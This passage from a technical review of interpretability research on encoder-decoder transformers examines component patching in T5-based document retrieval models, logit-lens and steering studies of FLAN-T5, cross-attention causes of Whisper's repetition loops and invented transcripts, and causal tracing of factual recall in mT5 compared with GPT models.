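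Kishore, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *IncDSI*, showed how much such a row can do. Their model has a BERT encoder and an output matrix but no decoder. To add a document, they fit its row $v_{\text{new}}$ and freeze everything else. Let $\bar q$ be the average encoded query for the new document, and let $z_j$ and $v_j$ be the average query and the row for existing document $j$. The new row should satisfy

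$$\bar q \cdot v_{\text{new}} > \max_j \bar q \cdot v_j, \qquad z_j \cdot v_{\text{new}} < z_j \cdot v_j \ \text{ for every } j.$$

The new document then ranks first for its own average query without outranking the correct document for any of the other queries. Fitting a row takes about 50 milliseconds, and the results on new documents are comparable to those from retraining. A model can thus learn a document without changing any layer that processes the query, although this doesn't show that T5 learns documents this way.

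### Three stages and three replacements

Reusch and Belinkov divided the decoder into stages by measuring how much each component adds to the residual stream. For every layer, they divided the length of a component's output by the length of the layer's total change:

$$\text{ratio}_c = \frac{\lVert c_{\text{out}} \rVert}{\lVert r_{\text{end}} - r_{\text{begin}} \rVert}.$$

MLPs contribute most in layers 0 to 6, cross-attention in layers 7 to 17, and MLPs again in layers 18 to 23. The researchers call these the priming, bridging and interaction stages, or Stages I, II and III.

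A long vector isn't necessarily important, so the researchers tested the stages by patching. They replaced all the outputs of one component type within a stage with either zeros or their average over correctly answered queries. Using the average removes only what is specific to each query. In a third test, they inserted the outputs of the pretrained T5-large for the same query to find out whether retrieval training had changed the component in a way that matters.

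The table gives the percentage of previously correct queries for which the relevant document lost first place.

| Component | Stage | NQ10k: zero | Average | Pretrained T5 | NQ320k: zero | Average | Pretrained T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention | I | 4.29 | 4.55 | 7.58 | 15.86 | 16.04 | 13.19 |
| Cross-attention | II | 21.72 | 20.45 | 17.93 | 50.62 | 53.30 | 24.96 |
| Cross-attention | III | 39.65 | 42.93 | 34.09 | 41.89 | 50.80 | 33.16 |
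| MLP | I | 92.86 | 0.76 | 5.30 | 34.40 | 3.39 | 14.62 |
| MLP | II | 7.83 | 5.56 | 7.07 | 30.30 | 17.47 | 14.62 |
| MLP | III | 96.72 | 48.23 | 74.49 | 99.28 | 71.48 | 92.69 |

The choice of replacement matters for the Stage I MLPs on NQ10k. Setting their outputs to zero ruins retrieval for 92.86% of queries, while replacing them with their averages affects only 0.76%. Later layers therefore depend on the output of these MLPs, but that output can be the same for every query. This makes sense because the decoder's only input is a start token, so its state is identical for all queries before the first cross-attention. After that, differences between queries can enter the decoder only through cross-attention, which adds little in the first seven layers.

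### How much each stage transfers

On NQ10k, averaging cross-attention in the six layers of Stage III caused about twice the loss of averaging it in the eleven layers of Stage II. On TriviaQA, the losses were 71.43% for Stage III and 54.44% for Stage II. These results don't fit the name "bridging stage", which suggests that the query enters the decoder mainly in Stage II. NQ320k was the only dataset where Stage II had the larger loss, and the difference was slight.

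The model still succeeded on nearly 80% of the NQ10k queries without query-specific cross-attention in Stage II. Query information reaches the decoder only through cross-attention, so the remaining layers must have supplied what was needed. This is possible because every layer's cross-attention reads the same $H$. Averaging cross-attention in all 24 layers would make the model return the same ranking for every query. The losses therefore measure how well the rest of the decoder can compensate for each stage, not the share of information that each stage transfers.

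Reusch and Belinkov suggest that the model may have acquired the Stage II mechanism in pretraining. The NQ320k results support this: the model lost 24.96% of queries when its cross-attention outputs were replaced with those from the pretrained T5, and 53.30% when they were replaced with average outputs. On NQ10k the figures were 17.93% and 20.45%, a difference of about ten queries out of roughly 400, so the pretrained outputs were hardly better there than average outputs, which carry no information about the query.

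### Do the last MLPs store the documents?

Retrieval training changed the Stage III MLPs most. Replacing their outputs with those of the pretrained T5 hurt retrieval even more than replacing them with averages, presumably because the pretrained MLPs promote ordinary words. Reusch and Belinkov infer that information about the document collection is probably in this stage.

But the identifiers are new tokens, and the decoder has to learn to produce states that match their rows in the output matrix. Pretrained MLPs can't do this, whether or not the trained ones contain facts about individual documents. An experimenter could also insert the Stage III MLPs from the models with ten missing documents into the complete model. A much larger loss for those ten documents than for the others would show that the MLPs hold document-specific information.

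The editing experiment also gives reason for caution. Zhang and colleagues got their best result, 68.6%, by editing layers 14 to 18. Editing layers 11 to 15 gave 65.9%, and editing layers 18 to 22, which nearly coincide with Stage III, gave only 53.6%. Their identifiers consist of several tokens, so the stages may fall in different layers. Even so, the best layers for adding documents need not be the ones where training stored the original documents, since an edit in layer 14 has more layers left in which to take effect than one in layer 18.

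### Why single-layer patches showed nothing

Reusch and Belinkov first patched each component in one layer at a time and saw no drop in performance. The model seemed able to recover from changes this small, possibly through redundancy, so they patched whole stages instead. In Whisper, by contrast, patching a single cross-attention head can visibly change the transcript.

Their measure may also have hidden some effects. It registers a change only when another document overtakes the right one, so it could miss a patch that lowers the right document's logit considerably but leaves it in first place. Zhang and colleagues instead measured the probability of the correct identifier token when they averaged single components in single layers of their T5-large model. They found drops, the largest for MLPs in the middle and final layers. The different identifiers might explain part of the contrast,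 but the logit difference between the right document and its closest competitor would test redundancy better than checking only whether the right document ranks first.

Patching by stage also can't show which layers within a stage matter. A large loss in Stage II could come from two of its eleven layers or from all of them. The stage boundaries are approximate, and Reusch and Belinkov note that the priming stage may last longer in models trained on larger collections.

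### A model with a third of its components

If some components contribute nothing specific to the query, the model should still work without them. Reusch and Belinkov removed self-attention from the whole decoder and cross-attention from Stage I, and replaced the MLP outputs in Stages I and II with their averages. This left 23 of the 72 components active: cross-attention in the last 17 layers and MLPs in the last six.

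On the test sets, the reduced model kept 94% of the original number of first-place hits for NQ10k, 82% for both NQ320k and the standard TriviaQA model, and 78% for the other two. The averaged MLPs still contribute constant vectors, which the model may depend on heavily, so the other two thirds of the decoder are not simply unnecessary.

On NQ320k, when each change was tested separately on the validation set, the losses added up to about 55% of correct queries. Applying all the changes together reduced first-place hits on the test set by only 18%. Many of the changes may affect the same queries. The reduced model may also get some queries right that the full model got wrong, and these count towards the remaining 82%.

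### From query words to identifiers

Cross-attention brings in information about the query, and the late MLPs are needed to identify the document. Reusch and Belinkov applied the logit lens to the outputs of cross-attention heads to see what information the heads pass to these MLPs.

The tokens with the highest scores were mostly words related to the query. For "who wrote the harry potter books", head 1 in layer 16 promoted "books", "authors" and the French word "ouvrage". For a question about a 2002 football championship, head 13 in the same layer promoted "football", "soccer" and "NFL", while head 1 promoted "year" in several forms. Reusch and Belinkov compare this to query expansion, in which a search engine adds related terms to a query.

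On NQ10k, identifiers made up only 0.10% of the 100 highest-scoring tokens in Stage II, although they account for nearly a quarter of the vocabulary. This doesn't quite rule out document information in the cross-attention outputs, which could lower the scores of all identifiers while still favouring the right one. Ranking the right identifier against only the other identifiers would test for this.

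The researchers partly addressed the problem with another calculation. Because the final residual stream is a sum of component outputs, they could compute the document scores from some of those outputs alone. With only the MLP outputs, 67% of the relevant documents on NQ10k kept first place and the rest stayed in the top ten. With only the cross-attention outputs, every relevant document fell below rank 100. Cross-attention therefore seems to affect the ranking through the MLPs. In mT5, by contrast, cross-attention appears to extract facts itself.

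Reusch and Belinkov also asked which earlier components activate the neurons in the Stage III MLPs. A neuron with input weights $w$ is active when $w \cdot r$ is positive. Since $r$ is a sum that includes each earlier component's output $c_{\text{out}}$, that component contributes $w \cdot c_{\text{out}}$. The largest contributions came from cross-attention in Stages II and III. This fits the proposed route from query words to identifiers, but the analysis only decomposes a run without patching. A path patch from cross-attention to these MLPs would test the route directly.

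They used a similar breakdown to argue that the Stage I MLPs trigger cross-attention. For each head, they took the source position with the highest score and calculated how much each earlier component added to that score. The Stage I MLPs added the most. However, an MLP output can add a lot to the highest score without changing where the head attends, if it raises the scores of all source positions equally. The calculation would be more convincing if it compared the highest score with the average score across source positions.

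### When the decoder has more than one token

Self-attention matters little in these models largely because the decoder has only one position. That position always gets a weight of 1, so each head's output is a fixed linear function of the normalized residual stream. Zeroing self-attention in a single stage lost between 1.52% and 6.57% of correct queries on NQ10k. On TriviaQA the loss reached 19.97%, so the model can make some use of even this limited operation.

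Zhang and colleagues studied a model with longer outputs. Its document identifiers are sequences of tokens, such as a code for a broad group of documents followed by codes for smaller groups within it. When the model predicts the first token, averaging self-attention has little or no effect, as in Reusch and Belinkov's models. For the next three tokens, averaging self-attention in early decoder layers noticeably lowers the probability of the right answer, because the model now has to use the tokens already written.

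Early cross-attention also becomes more important after the first token. Once the broad group is determined, the decoder may be able to retrieve more specific information from the query straight away. If so, a priming stage that doesn't use the query occurs partly because decoding starts from an uninformative token, and a translation model in the middle of a sentence may not have such a stage.

Earlier work on translation also found a different balance. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed attention heads from an English-to-French transformer with six layers per stack and 16 heads per attention sublayer. Keeping only the best head in any one decoder self-attention layer barely changed translation quality. Doing the same to cross-attention in the last layer cut the BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, from 36.05 to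 22.49. In the retrieval model, Reusch and Belinkov found that the last layer needs only its MLP.

When Michel and colleagues pruned heads across all layers, the model still produced reasonable translations with only 20% of its decoder self-attention heads left, but removing more than 60% of the cross-attention heads severely degraded the translations. Translation, like retrieval, depends strongly on cross-attention. But these experiments always left some self-attention in place, so they give no reason to think that a translation decoder could work without any. In Mąka and colleagues' tests on German pronouns, suppressing a single decoder self-attention head lowered accuracy by more than 10 points.

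### Changing predictions in FLAN-T5

FLAN-T5 writes ordinary text, so its decoder has a growing prefix. Sun, Yong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Instruction-Following Capabilities in Seq2Seq Models*, applied the logit lens to its decoder layers and found that the favoured tokens change sharply with depth. In one example, an instruction required the word "lacking". At the point where the large model could have written it, the word had these ranks:

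| Decoder layer | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 22 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank of "lacking" | 192 | 852 | 5,585 | 3,992 | 1,156 | 164 | 108 | 180 | 5 |

Sun and colleagues attribute such shifts to repeated cross-attention to the encoder. This is plausible because each layer can bring in new information about the instruction, but they did not ablate or patch cross-attention, and self-attention and MLPs also change the residual stream. In the retrieval models, identifiers already separate from ordinary words in the ranking during Stage I, where MLPs dominate and cross-attention has little effect. Replacing FLAN-T5's cross-attention outputs with averages, a few layers at a time, would show whether the ranks still move the same way.

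Intermediate T5 states may also be hard to read through the output matrix, because training never requires them to predict a token. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. It could make a word's rank jump even if the information about it changes smoothly.

The shifts matter for DoLa, a method that tries to improve a model's answers by contrasting its last layer with an earlier one. If $\ell_N$ are the final logits and $\ell_M$ those read from the earlier layer, DoLa uses

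$$\tilde\ell = \ell_N + \lambda(\ell_N - \ell_M),$$

which favours tokens that gained support late. It moved "lacking" from fifth place to first. Across a benchmark of checkable instructions, however, it raised the smallest model's accuracy from 20.38% to 22.90% and lowered that of the three larger ones, in one case by only 0.12 points.

Sun and colleagues had more success with steering, which adds a fixed vector to the decoder's state. They computed the vector from gradients on 100 examples with instructions to end a proverb with a word other than the familiar one. On 300 other examples, adding the vector at layer 10 of 24 raised the large model's accuracy from 52.0% to 99.7%. Adding it much earlier or later helped far less.

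Layer 10 would fall in Stage II of the retrieval model, but the match may be a coincidence. The researchers chose the best layer and strength by trying many on the test examples, and a vector added at that layer can affect the output through every later component. The experiment shows that a change halfway through the decoder can redirect the answer, but it doesn't show that the unmodified model resolves the conflict at that depth or that cross-attention is involved.

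## Whisper's cross-attention: repeated and invented text

Whisper sometimes writes the same word or phrase repeatedly. Glazer and colleagues saw this with repetitive recordings, with speakers who switched languages, and with noisy or fragmentary audio. When someone says "hey" ten times, for example, Whisper may write it hundreds of times. It also invents text for recordings that contain no speech. Researchers have tried to trace both failures to particular components. Cross-attention is an obvious candidate because it is the decoder's only source of information about the audio.

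### The repetition experiment

Glazer and colleagues collected 102 Japanese and English recordings on which Whisper large-v3 tends to loop. In each of the 32 decoder layers, they either set the output of cross-attention, self-attention or the MLP to zero or replaced it with the output from a clean recording that causes no loop.

Changing cross-attention in layer 23 stopped the repetition in 76% of cases, and changing it in layer 18 stopped it in another 13%. Targeting only head 13 in layer 18 reduced repetition by 78.1%. Changing self-attention or the MLPs had no measurable effect. Glazer and colleagues conclude that a few cross-attention components control repetition, and that engineers could adjust them without harming normal transcription.

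Changing self-attention or an MLP ended no loops, which is evidence that loops are not so fragile that any disturbance can end them. Selecting the best layer after the fact probably doesn't explain the result either. With 102 recordings, a rate of 76% has a sampling error of about 4 points, so choosing the best of 96 sites could inflate the rate a little but could hardly account for all of it.

The 78.1% figure is hard to interpret because no whole number of recordings out of 102 gives it (79 would be 77.5% and 80 would be 78.4%). It may describe a different set of recordings, or a reduction in the amount of repeated text. If it refers to the same recordings as the other figures, layer 23 and head 13 together cover 89% of the loops, and about 65% (76 + 78 − 89) are loops that either change would stop on its own. Those loops would depend on both components, so neither would be the single place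 where repetition arises.

Glazer and colleagues call head 13 one of 640 attention heads in the model, but 640 is the number of cross-attention heads alone. The decoder also has 640 self-attention heads and the encoder has another 640, for a total of 1,920. The researchers don't explain how they found head 13, or whether they screened every cross-attention head or only the 20 in layer 18. They also report no test on recordings that weren't used to select the head, so it is unclear how well the result would hold for other languages or other causes of looping.

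### Fewer repetitions and correct transcripts

More importantly, neither the preprint nor the version that Glazer and colleagues published at AAAI reports a word error rate after the patch. A transcript that breaks off after one word or copies the donor's sentence would also contain no loop. No measurement therefore supports the claim that engineers could fix loops without harming normal transcription.

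Whisper can also write too few repetitions. *Repetition, Not Length* (2026) joined copies of a spoken word so that the true count was known. Whisper large-v3 typically wrote a quarter of the repetitions, and it returned no transcript in 60 of 108 trials. A recognizer without a language-model decoder typically got the full count. If a speaker says "hey" ten times, a patch that reduces hundreds of copies in the transcript to two leaves too few instead of too many.

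Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, scored both errors on 1,440 recordings with a known number of repetitions. At the 95th percentile, the ratio of repetitions written to repetitions spoken was 1.00 for large-v3, so runaway loops were rare, but 18.3 for large-v3-turbo. Loops also seem to be rare in ordinary speech. Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026), in *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, found loops in only 18 of 3,611 human-checked large-v3 transcripts of business calls. Glazer's 102 recordings are therefore unusual cases, and applying the patch to all audio could do more harm than good.

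### What starts a loop

If patching a head stops a loop, that head didn't necessarily cause it. Suppose head 13 normally tracks how far the decoder has got through the recording. Near the end of a clean recording, its output might indicate that no speech remains. Inserting that output into a looping run could make the decoder stop, even if the original fault was in the encoder or in decoder self-attention.

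Setting the head's output to zero can't supply such a signal, so separate results for patching and ablation would help, but Glazer and colleagues don't give them. They also don't explain how they matched output positions between the runs, which needs explaining because a loop of several hundred tokens continues long after a clean transcript would have ended.

They hypothesize that the decoder first loses its alignment with the audio, which triggers the loop, and that self-attention then reflects the repetition. They base this on one repetitive transcript, in which the cross-attention output in layer 18 starts out large and then shrinks, while the self-attention output grows and stays large. The hypothesis fits the usual pattern described in *NPUsper*, where attention moves forward through the audio as the decoder writes content words.

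The hypothesis fits the clean-audio patch better than the ablation. If the loop starts because cross-attention's contribution fades, removing that contribution completely should not help. Ablation could help if the large initial output were the problem, but a trace of vector lengths can't establish that.

Decoder layers 18 and 23 are not necessary for looping in general. Large-v3-turbo has only four decoder layers, yet it loops more than large-v3. Its remaining layers may have taken over the function of those two layers.

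Changes before the decoder can also cause loops. As described earlier, Whisper's decoder often repeats itself when it reads encoder layer 30 instead of the encoder's final output. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) masked 30% of the audio and counted the words that several recognizers added. Loops made up 86% of the additions for Whisper small and 35% for large-v3, but less than 2% for wav2vec2, which has no language model. The paper presents this as strong evidence that the decoder drives repetition.

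However, in the same test, 49% to 57% of the additions from Granite-Speech contained loops. Granite-Speech heavily compresses the audio before passing it to a language model. The figure was only 3% for a recognizer that uses the language model Qwen3 and compresses the audio less. How audio reaches the decoder therefore seems to matter too, although these models differ in many other ways.

Patching at different times could help distinguish a component that triggers a loop from one that keeps it going. An experimenter could force a prefix that already contains several repetitions and change head 13 only after that prefix. If the loop stops, the head helps to sustain it. If the change works only before the first repetition, the head is more likely to be involved in starting the loop. Word error rates on fresh recordings, both with and without loops, would show whether either change is a useful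 repair.

### Text without speech

When a recording contains no speech, the correct transcript is empty. Zolkepli ran large-v3 on 42 recordings of room tone, and it produced output for every one, though 38% of the outputs contained no words, only something like a full stop. Much of the invented text is stock phrases. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) found a set of phrases that recur so often that deleting them from finished transcripts lowers the word error rate. In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) found that large-v3 transcribed 55.2% of a set of city sounds as "so".

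Reported rates depend heavily on the definition. Whisper estimates the probability that a recording contains no speech, and its software can use this no-speech probability to discard a transcript. Some researchers count the text before this filter and others count what remains after it, as Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, do. These are three rates for large-v3 on the same collection, UrbanSound8K:

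| Study | What counts as invented text | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Any output | 99.97% |
| *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* | A no-speech probability below 0.6, or an average log-probability above −1 | 95.98% |
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | Any output left after discarding recordings with a no-speech probability above 0.6 | 76.08% |

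The second definition uses the model's confidence scores, not the text, to predict whether the software would keep a transcript.

### Testing whether a transcript needs the audio

*Residual Stream Contrast* detects invented text by giving the decoder the same transcript twice, once with the real audio and once with null audio. Let $r(H,y)$ be the decoder's residual streams when it reads encoder output $H$ with transcript $y$ as its prefix. The test compares

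$$r(H_{\text{real}}, y) \quad \text{with} \quad r(H_{\text{null}}, y).$$

If the two are similar, the transcript hardly depended on the recording. This amounts to patching all of $H$ with the prefix fixed, but measuring the change in the decoder's internal states instead of its next word.

On a strict subset of 325 cases, the method reached an AUROC of 0.948, meaning it would rank a random invented transcript as more suspicious than a random genuine one 94.8% of the time. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of genuine transcripts, it catches 82.2% of invented ones. On a larger set of 1,663 cases, its AUROC was 0.051 higher than that of Whisper's average log-probability. Log-probability is a weaker test because Whisper can assign a high probability to a stock phrase whatever the audio.

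Some invented text does depend on the audio, however. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala give the example of a barking dog that Whisper transcribed as "dog, dog, dog, dog". Replacing that recording with null audio would probably change the decoder's states considerably, so anyone relying on a contrast score could mistake the transcript for a genuine one.

*Residual Stream Contrast* traces the signal to a few cross-attention heads in Whisper small, especially head 8 in layer 8. These heads' responses are the most informative about whether real audio is present, so they are good candidates for patching. But the contrast replaces all of $H$ at once, so it doesn't show whether any one head causes the invented text. Replacing only head 8's output with its null-audio value and measuring the logits of a correct transcript would show how much the decoder relies on that head.

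Jasiński and colleagues found a less concentrated signal in large-v3. They trained classifiers on the decoder's states to detect invented text in the business calls. Simple classifiers reached an AUROC of 81% to 82% in layers 14 to 16, with little variation across the middle of the decoder. More complex classifiers did about equally well with the outputs of self-attention (87.5%) and cross-attention (86.1%).

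These results don't rule out a few influential heads. Once a head adds information to the residual stream, later layers can read it and pass it on, so a classifier may find it in many places. The studies also used different models, and the business calls contained speech, so some of the invented text there may have a different cause.

### Reducing invented text

Several interventions reduce invented text in large-v3. The table gives their results on UrbanSound8K and their word error rates on clean English audiobook recordings from LibriSpeech. The starting rates of invented text differ because the term is defined differently across the results, so the final rates are not directly comparable.

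| Intervention | Invented text | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Masking three groups of decoder self-attention heads | 99.97% → 24.10% | 2.12% → 3.57% |
| Fine-tuning the same heads | 99.97% → 15.51% | 2.12% → 2.19% |
| Steering ten features in the last encoder layer | 95.98% → 30.68% | 2.11% → 2.38% |
| Projection in decoder layer 28, for likely non-speech only | 76.08% → 2.74% | 4.06% → 6.17% |
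| Projection in decoder layer 28, for every recording | 76.08% → 0.87% | 4.06% → 12.95% |

Wang and colleagues produced the first two results. They attribute most of the invented text to three of 20 heads, numbered 1, 6 and 11. But they masked or trained the heads with those numbers in every decoder layer, a total of 96 of the 640 self-attention heads. Head 1 in one layer has no special connection to head 1 in another, so this is a much broader intervention than Glazer's single-head patch.

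The groups also interact. Masking number 1 alone lowered the rate by more than 30 points, but masking 1 and 11 together left it at 70.03%, slightly higher than masking 1 alone. Adding number 0 to the best three raised the rate from 24.10% to 28.91% and increased the word error rate to 15.87%. Assigning each group a fixed share of the invented text is therefore misleading. Wang and colleagues did not mask cross-attention heads, so their results don't show that self-attention matters more than cross-attention. Their results also don't conflict with Glazer's null result for self-attention, which concerned loops and changes to one layer at a time.

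The steering result and the reduction in Whisper small described earlier both come from the sparse-autoencoder study. The researchers trained a classifier to predict which non-speech recordings would trigger invented text, then took the ten most predictive encoder features. During transcription, they shifted each feature by five times its average activation, away from the direction that predicted invented text. Shifting the whole encoder state along the average difference between recordings that did and didn't trigger invented text was much less effective, lowering the rate only to 90.21%.

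Steering made Chinese transcription much less accurate, raising the character error rate on one test set from 9.29% to 42.87%. Passing the encoder states through the autoencoder without steering raised it to 19.09% on average across layers, probably because the autoencoder's training data lacked Chinese speech.

The study also shows that a low rate of invented text doesn't by itself mean an intervention worked. Steering the first encoder layer of Whisper small reduced the rate to 0.89%, but it disrupted recognition altogether, raising the word error rate on clean English speech to 124%.

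Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala edit the decoder instead. They compared its states for non-speech recordings that produced text with those for recordings that Whisper correctly left blank, and found the $r$ main directions in which the two differ. If the rows of $B$ are these directions, the method replaces a decoder state $h$ with

$$\tilde h = h - \alpha\,(hB^\top)B.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this removes the part of $h$ that lies along those directions. For large-v3, they chose four directions in layer 28. They selected these settings on one set of recordings and tested them on others, so their result is better evidence that the method works in practice than a result from the selection set would be.

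The projection works mainly by raising the no-speech probability above 0.6, so that the software discards the transcript. It may not change the words the decoder would otherwise write. When the researchers applied it to every recording, it also rejected 10.50% of the clean speech clips, which accounts for most of the increase in word errors. That share fell to 2.86% when they applied it only to recordings that Whisper had already flagged as possible non-speech. *AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues, 2026) reported a 70% reduction in false speech detections from steering the encoder, but that result is also based on the no-speech probability instead of the text.

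LibriSpeech is also an easy test of whether a method preserves speech, because it consists of long, clear sentences. A brief "thank you" is harder to distinguish from a phrase that Whisper invents. Zolkepli tested a Malay version of Whisper whose training included non-speech audio. This model wrote words for 16.7% of the room-tone recordings, compared with 61.9% for large-v3, but recognized 41.1% of genuine spoken phrases, compared with 69.8%. Training on both silence and recordings of the stock phrases avoided this trade-off. The best such model wrote words for 2.4% of the room-tone recordings and recognized 82.7% of the phrases.

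### Is the fault in the encoder or the decoder?

Zolkepli attributes invented text to the decoder, which has learned to write fluent text and relies on learned language patterns when the audio offers little evidence. The sparse-autoencoder study partly disagrees. It argues that the problem already shows in the encoder states, because steering the encoder works nearly as well as changing the decoder.

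A successful intervention doesn't by itself show whether the encoder or the decoder is at fault, because the output $D(H,p)$ depends on both. Steering the encoder gives $D(H+\delta,p)$, and fine-tuning the decoder gives $D'(H,p)$. Either can produce a blank transcript, whichever stack is at fault. For example, a decoder that mishandles a good $H$ might still stop producing text if $\delta$ is large enough.

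Wang's fine-tuning experiment is more informative than the others because it left the encoder unchanged. The fine-tuned decoder received the same $H$ as the original, yet it produced no text for about 84% of the city sounds and still transcribed speech almost as accurately as before. $H$ must therefore have contained enough information to separate most of those sounds from speech, which counts against the idea that the encoder doesn't represent the absence of speech.

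The information also reaches the decoder's states. Glazer and colleagues trained classifiers on the decoder's state at the last token of each transcript. In layers 10 to 28, the classifiers separated speech from non-speech with 100% accuracy, even though the researchers had chosen non-speech recordings that Whisper transcribed as coherent words. This test is weaker than it looks because the last token comes after the whole transcript, so a classifier could succeed by recognizing short stock phrases, without any information about the sound.

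The encoder explanation may still hold in a weaker form, in which the encoder represents a noise as non-speech but also gives it some features that resemble speech. The classifiers in the sparse-autoencoder study give this some support. They predicted from large-v3's encoder states which non-speech recordings would trigger text, with an average AUROC of about 0.8 and the best results in the last layers. But their labels came from the decoder's confidence scores, so the classifiers may have detected whatever the decoder reacts to, including harmless differences between sounds.

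Two blog posts on another encoder-decoder speech model tried to test the question directly. *Where Do AED Hallucinations Come From?* (2026) examines whether the encoder fails to represent the difference between speech and non-speech, or represents it but the decoder ignores it. A classifier could separate speech from silence and noise almost perfectly from the first encoder layer on, which favours the explanation that the decoder ignores the difference.

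The second post, *AED Hallucinations*, describes intervening along the direction that separates speech from non-speech. Pushing 100 non-speech recordings further towards non-speech eliminated the output for 18 of the roughly 35 that had produced text. Pushing them towards speech led to text for several recordings that had previously produced none, including one with more than 100 repetitions of "I'm". The post concludes that the decoder causes the hallucinations.

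The encoder represents the difference between speech and non-speech, and the decoder responds to it, since changing it changes the output. Neither original explanation therefore fits. The decoder may need a stronger non-speech signal than real recordings provide. All 18 successful changes were at least 2.7 times as large as the distance between the average speech and non-speech states, so they probably moved the encoder well outside its normal range. Only one of 100 speech recordings changed, but this was a mild test because the method hardly steers recordings that already look like speech.

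A patch with natural values would be more informative. The experimenter would pair a noise that makes Whisper invent text with a similar noise that it leaves blank, then copy only the coordinate along the speech direction from the second to the first. If the text disappears, ordinary variation in the encoder's speech signal helps determine when Whisper invents text. If the text remains, the experimenter could copy other parts of $H$ to find what the decoder is responding to. The test should count words with the no-speech filter off, so that a change in the filter's score isn't mistaken for a change in the transcript.

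The comparison with Qwen2-Audio that helped with the "rice" errors could provide a second test, again only if the two encoders are identical. If Whisper writes "thank you" for a non-speech recording and Qwen2-Audio correctly reports no speech, that would suggest the fault is in Whisper's decoder. Recordings that mislead both models would be better for finding a fault in the encoder.

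## Tracing facts through both stacks of mT5

Factual recall allows a closer comparison between architectures than speech errors do. Researchers developed a detailed account of how GPT models recall facts and later ran nearly the same experiments on mT5.

### The account from GPT models

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used causal tracing on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 XL completes with "Seattle". Across 1,000 facts, adding noise to the subject (here the Space Needle) lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one state at the last subject token, in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 of these points.

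At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues call this the early site. They also found a late site at the last token of the prompt, where attention mattered more. They proposed that middle-layer MLPs recall facts about the subject and that attention in higher layers copies them to the last token.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, expanded this into three steps. For the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", these are:

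1. Early MLPs add many attributes of the company to the state at "Music".
2. Information about the relation, "is owned by", reaches the last token.
3. Attention at the last token uses the relation to extract "Apple" from the subject's state.

Geva and colleagues inferred the order of the last two steps from attention knockout in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Blocking attention from the last token to the subject lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%, with the largest effect in the middle and upper layers. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. They also applied the logit lens to each sublayer's output in GPT-2 XL. In 68.2% of prompts, at least one attention output had the final answer as its top token, compared with 31.3% for MLP outputs.

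Part of this pattern follows from two constraints in GPT's design that don't apply in an encoder. Among the subject tokens, only the last can attend to the whole name. The early site also has to fade before the top layer, because no later layer reads it.

### The early site fills the encoder

Fierro and colleagues tested the account in mT5-xl, which has 3.7 billion parameters and 24 layers in each stack, and in two multilingual decoder-only models, XGLM and EuroLLM. They used facts in English and ten other languages and kept only those that each model completed correctly. For mT5, this left 40.0% of the English prompts and 8.7% of the Japanese ones.

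mT5 learned to fill in blanks, so its encoder receives a sentence such as "The capital of France is", followed by a marker for the missing word. The decoder receives a start token and the same marker, and its next token should be "Paris". If the model writes an article first, the researchers add it to the decoder prefix. The subject is therefore in the encoder, while the "last token" is a position in the decoder.

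The researchers added noise to the subject tokens and restored either one state or the MLP or attention outputs in a window of three layers. For the answer $o$, the effect is

$$\mathrm{logit}_{\text{restored}}(o) - \mathrm{logit}_{\text{corrupted}}(o).$$

They averaged the results over ten noise samples and relied on logits because probabilities exaggerated the importance of some tokens.

mT5 has an early site at the last subject token, but it spans all the encoder layers. The first subject token matters almost as much. EuroLLM has an early site in its lower layers, as GPT does, while XGLM has no early MLP site at all, although it is decoder-only too.

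Part of the mT5 result follows from the connection between the stacks, since the decoder can still read a state restored in the last encoder layer. But this connection doesn't guarantee that restoring a few MLP outputs at one position will help, so the results suggest that MLPs throughout the encoder carry useful information about the subject. The results don't show what that information is, because the noise hides the subject's identity, and a restored MLP output could help by identifying France without containing "Paris".

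*Masked diffusion models* help separate the effect of bidirectional attention from the effect of having two stacks. They generate text by filling in masked positions over several rounds, using a single stack in which every position can attend to every other. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) compared two of them, LLaDA and Dream, with ordinary language models of similar size. In both diffusion models, the early site was at the last subject token in the early to middle layers, as in the ordinary models, but it was weaker and more diffuse.

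Bidirectional attention alone therefore doesn't extend the early site to the top of a stack, and neither does training on blanks, since masked diffusion models are also trained that way. This supports the explanation that mT5's early site extends so far because the decoder attends to the output of the last encoder layer. The importance of mT5's first subject token may instead come from bidirectional attention, which lets that token take in information from the rest of the name. In Park and Jo's models, changing a fact also worked well at the first subject token, though less well than at the last.

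mT5 also has a late site shortly before the final decoder layers, in both self-attention and MLPs. Its self-attention has a different role from GPT's, however. In GPT, self-attention at the last token can read the subject directly, but in mT5's decoder it can read only the short prefix. If restoring its output brings back "Paris", that information must have entered the clean run earlier, through cross-attention.

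### Blocking cross-attention

To find which decoder layers use each part of the source, Fierro and colleagues blocked cross-attention from the last decoder position to chosen source tokens in windows of four layers. They then measured the relative change in the answer's probability, $(P_{\text{blocked}} - P)/P$.

Blocking the subject tokens had the largest effect in the later decoder layers, after about layer 15. Blocking the other source words had an effect throughout the decoder, with peaks in the early and later layers. EuroLLM gave a similar curve for these words, so this departure from the GPT pattern is not specific to encoder-decoders.

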